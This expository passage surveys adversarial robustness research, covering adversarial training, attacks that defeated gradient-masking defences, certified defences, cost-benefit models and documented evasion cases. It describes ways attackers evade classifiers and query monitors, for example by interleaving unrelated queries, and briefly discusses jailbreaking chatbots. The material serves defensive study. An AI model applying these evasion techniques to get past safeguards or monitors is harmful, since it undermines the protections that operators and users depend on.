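The most successful way to harden a model is adversarial training. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimax problem, in which one side minimises what the other maximises:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low, averaged over the training examples.

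In practice, training alternates between attacking the network and updating it. The developer takes a batch of training images, attacks each one using the network's current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. The attacks are computed afresh for the next batch because the weights have changed. If each attack found the worst possible change, following the gradient computed on the altered images would also reduce the worst-case loss. Real attacks only come close to the worst change, so the method is an approximation.

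The inner problem can be solved exactly for the toy malware scanner. The worst change lowers a malicious file's score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so every nonzero weight helps the attacker. Adversarial training keeps large weights only on measurements that differ between malicious and harmless files by more than the attacker can erase. The scanner thus stops relying on what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features.

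### Why most other defences failed

Many other defences seemed to work until someone designed an attack specifically for them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The next year they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on "obfuscated gradients", a form of the gradient masking that Papernot and colleagues had described in 2016. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

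For example, suppose the toy scanner rounds each measurement to one decimal place before scoring a file. A tiny change to a measurement usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the fast gradient sign method doesn't indicate which way to change the measurements. But an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding were not there. This gives the same signs as before, and changing the measurements from (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) still gets the malicious file past the scanner.

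Other defences altered each input at random, which made the gradient different every time, but an attacker can average it over many runs. Some networks had gradients that shrank almost to zero or grew uncontrollably, and attackers got round this by rewriting the calculation.

The developers of these defences had mostly tested them with standard attacks that follow the gradient, and took an attack's failure as evidence that the model was robust. One way to check whether the attack itself is faulty is to remove the limit on the size of the change, since an attacker who can alter every pixel completely should always succeed. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one attack without a limit still left a network 16% accurate, which showed that the attack was not working properly.

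Adversarial training can cause the same problem if the network learns to resist only one particular attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Some networks trained to resist such changes withstood one attack on 75% to 84% of images, but another on only 35% to 61%. The first attack, which the developers had also used in training, follows the gradient at every step. The second tries random changes and keeps those that help. On these networks, the pixels ranked most promising by gradient tended to be among the least useful to change.

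### How robust are the best models?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tries to avoid weak tests by using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including one that needs no gradient. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 75.28% with a max-norm limit of 8/255, which lets an attacker shift each pixel by up to eight brightness levels. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 reached at most 45.8%. The improvement is substantial, but the best network still gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack.

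The record network gets 93.6% of ordinary images right, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended network, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel compared 41 hardened CIFAR-10 networks with published results for undefended networks of exactly the same design, and the hardened ones were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average.

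The loss is greater on harder tasks. The table combines the records set in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) with Bunzel's figures for the ten most robust networks on each benchmark. CIFAR-100 has tiny photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Benchmark | Limit on the change | Record robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy, average of top ten | Points below the best undefended network |
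|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 75.28% | 93.65% | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 44.78% | 74.87% | 21.21 |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 62.12% | 77.94% | 13.06 |

Amini and colleagues set these records by adding a step to networks that others had already trained on attacks. When a value inside the network is close to its usual average, the step replaces it with that average. This erases small variations that an attacker could exploit but that matter little for ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. However, the step makes the gradient zero for the values it replaces, much like the rounding in the toy scanner. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, which gives some protection against a falsely high result, but an attack designed for this step might still lower the figure.

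Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, each training step takes nine times the usual amount, because the developer has to attack every image first. The most robust networks are also large and need far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, using more than $10^{21}$ calculations, and it reached a robust accuracy of about 74%.

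They then estimated how much computation it would take to match people, who got about 90% of the attacked images right in a small test. Even with unlimited training images, current methods would need about $10^{30}$ calculations, which would take 25,000 of 2024's leading chips roughly 3,000 years. Better methods could reduce the number of calculations needed, but spending more on existing methods will not.

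A model's robustness to one kind of change is a poor guide to its robustness to others. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) showed in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that hardening a model against one kind can make it more vulnerable to another. They proved that some trade-off between the two is unavoidable in a simple statistical model. When they trained a handwritten-digit network against attacks bounded by three different norms, its robust accuracy was only 50%, partly because of masked gradients. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that existing defences gave little protection against attacks their developers had not anticipated. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a score of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 about how a model would handle a rotated picture, a sticker or a rewritten spam message.

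### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer for a particular input. The proof is simple for the toy scanner. The malicious file scores 0.8, and changing each measurement by up to 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The score stays above zero, so no attack within that limit can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

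A verification program can calculate the range of values that each layer of a deep network could produce. Because the calculation has to allow for every possibility, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and the program often fails to prove that an input is safe even when it is.

Randomised smoothing works with a network of any design. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and gives the most common answer. If a share $q$ of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then no change with a Euclidean norm below

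$$\sigma \times \Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can alter the result. Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but here it is a guarantee about the combined answer.

With noise of 0.25 and 99% agreement, the guarantee covers changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.58. The standard max-norm limit allows every value of a CIFAR-10 image to shift by eight brightness levels. That shift has a Euclidean norm of 1.74, three times as large, so the guarantee does not cover it. More noise could widen the guarantee, but it would also make the images harder to classify. The defender also has to run the network hundreds or thousands of times per image to estimate $q$ reliably. Fenaux and colleagues consider provable defences often impractical because they require this much computation.

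Even if a certificate took little compute to produce, it would guarantee only that the model's answer stays the same under input changes up to a certain size. The answer could still be wrong, and an attacker who can make larger changes could still alter it.

### When is a robust model worth the cost?

Given these drawbacks, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should put accuracy first and manage attacks in other ways. They estimate that making a model robust can multiply its training cost by 100 to more than 1,000. That is far above the ninefold increase for a single training step, although larger networks and datasets would explain some of the difference.

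Their argument starts from a simple calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model is as accurate under attack as it is on ordinary inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving out the cost of training, the robust model is then worth having only if

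$$A\,p > z$$

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate.

No robust model does as well under attack as the calculation assumes, but equal costs are just as unrealistic. Raff and colleagues themselves note that a bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not one that a fraudster has moved abroad. Goodfellow's rule for judging a defence can include this difference. If $G$ is the accuracy gained under attack, $L$ the accuracy lost otherwise, and $c_a$ and $c_n$ the costs of an adversarial and an ordinary error, the defence is worth having when

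$$p\,G\,c_a > (1-p)\,L\,c_n$$

For the record CIFAR-10 network, $G$ is about 75 points if attacks always fool the undefended network, and $L$ is 5.9 points. If adversarial and ordinary errors are equally harmful, more than 7% of inputs would have to be attacks for the robust network to be the better choice. If each adversarial error did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about 0.08%, or one input in 1,300. The case against robust models is therefore strong where attacks are rare and their effects are easy to fix, but much weaker where a single successful attack does serious damage.

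### The documented cases

Raff and colleagues also sort attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows. In their own judgement, black-box and grey-box evasion are realistic, but white-box evasion is impractical against an average company because an attacker with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital scan could change the patient's record instead.

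In the version published in 2025, Raff and colleagues examine eight documented cases, most from MITRE's catalogue. Two involved copying a translation model and search results rather than evasion. The table shows the other six.

| Target | What happened | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware scanner | Outside testers hid malware by adding text from the product's list of safe files | A robust model |
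| Face-recognition company | A badly configured server exposed code and training data | Better basic security, with a robust model as a second line of defence |
| Face-recognition system | Researchers avoided recognition with a printed pattern on a hat | Crop out the pattern or have a person look |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers copied the filter using data it left in emails, then evaded the original | None, because other layers of protection remained |
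| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to obtain $77 million | Fingerprints, or registration in person |
| Speaker-recognition system | Researchers played a sound that made it accept the wrong person | Accept only registered devices |

Criminals are known to have profited in only one of the six cases, the tax fraud, and they used deepfakes instead of small perturbations. Raff and colleagues suggest a robust model in two cases. In one, customers had the product on their own computers and could take it apart. In the other, a leak could have given attackers similar knowledge.

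The researchers did not test their suggested responses, so the table shows only what might have worked. They based their view that Proofpoint needed no further protection partly on the company's own reply to the report of the flaw.

### Protecting the system

Raff and colleagues recommend three ways to make evasion harder without changing the model's training method:

- Restrict who can use the model, for example by requiring a credit card to sign up, and add hand-written rules that are hard to get round.
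- Retrain the model regularly, for instance every three months, so that an attack stops working before it has repaid the effort.
- Check a random sample of the model's answers carefully, and investigate customers who use the service in unexpected ways.

Random checks also give an upper bound on $p$. If a company checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that successful attacks make up less than 1% of its traffic. That is useful for spam filtering, but a sample this small would not reveal one malicious file in a million.

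Defenders can also detect attackers who search for an adversarial example by querying the model. Each attempt is usually a slightly altered copy of the last, so a monitor can check for near-duplicates without determining whether any single image is adversarial. Eykholt and colleagues (2024) tested three such monitors on CIFAR-10 networks. Each compared a new image with the previous 50, and the attack counted as a failure if the monitor detected a near-duplicate before the network made an error.

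The monitors caught between 66% and 92% of attempts at a black-box attack that needs no gradient. All three monitors did better when protecting an adversarially trained network, because fooling that network took more queries. Hardening the model and monitoring its use therefore support each other. The researchers also tested a white-box attack, but they ran it on the monitored system. An attacker who had the weights would run the search on a private computer, where no monitor could detect it.

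The same study ran one of the monitors on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, and the monitor raised no false alarms. Real users may trigger some, because people often upload several edits of the same photograph.

A patient attacker can hide from the monitor by sending unrelated images between attempts. The monitor still caught most attacks with gaps of 35 unrelated rounds, but longer gaps let nearly all of them through because the earlier attempts had dropped out of its memory. Eykholt and colleagues accept that monitoring can only slow down a determined attacker, but argue that this still helps because it gives the defender time to respond. They also argue that researchers too often dismiss any defence that is not nearly perfect.

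### What these measures cannot stop

Query limits do little against transfer attacks, because an attacker can prepare the input on a public model and submit it once. When Fenaux and colleagues tested nine such attacks on CIFAR-10, the attacks raised the average error rate of undefended networks from 6% to 77%. Against defended networks, the same attacks raised it from 12% to only 21%, even when the attacker prepared the inputs on a defended model. The most effective attack raised it to 29%. A defended model therefore resists transfer attacks from outsiders much better than its robust accuracy suggests.

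In authority laundering, the queries come from innocent readers who ask a chatbot about an altered picture, so a credit-card check or a search for near-duplicate queries would find nothing wrong.

Secrecy is also a fragile defence. Once a company publishes a model's weights, as Google did with Gmail's file router, white-box evasion is practical without a break-in. Raff and colleagues' advice suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers better than one that publishes it or installs it on customers' devices.

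Fenaux and colleagues found much less benefit in hiding only whether a model has been hardened. Revealing this helped an attacker in 11 of 18 comparisons, but never by more than about one percentage point.

Raff and colleagues do recommend that some organizations work on robust models: governments and their suppliers, banks, and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. They also expect attacks on models to matter more as companies fix their ordinary security problems, because fooling the model may become the easiest attack left.

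Where robustness is needed, a defence designed for one task can have fewer drawbacks than a general one. For instance, a malware detector can count features only as evidence that a file is malicious. An attacker then cannot lower the score by adding innocent content. The toy scanner would have to give up its negative weight, and with it some useful evidence that a file is harmless.

### What counts as robust?

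Even the standard CIFAR-10 test defines success imperfectly, because it counts an image's original label as correct as long as no pixel changes by more than eight brightness levels. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that an attack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. Some had become ambiguous or looked more like another class. A network that classified these images as people do would be marked wrong on some of them, so a perfect score is neither possible nor desirable. The researchers want attacks that produce only images that people would still give their original labels, but checking this requires human judgement, which the limit on pixel changes was meant to avoid.

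Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models make the problem harder to define, solve and evaluate. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Text also has no obvious equivalent of limiting the change to each pixel to eight brightness levels. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, which adds the judge's errors to the result.

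Automated attacks on text are also often less effective than requests rewritten by hand. A chatbot may therefore resist every automated attack in a test and still fail against a patient user, much as earlier image defences passed tests that relied on misleading gradients. When a company changes a commercial model without notice, other researchers may be unable to repeat the test.
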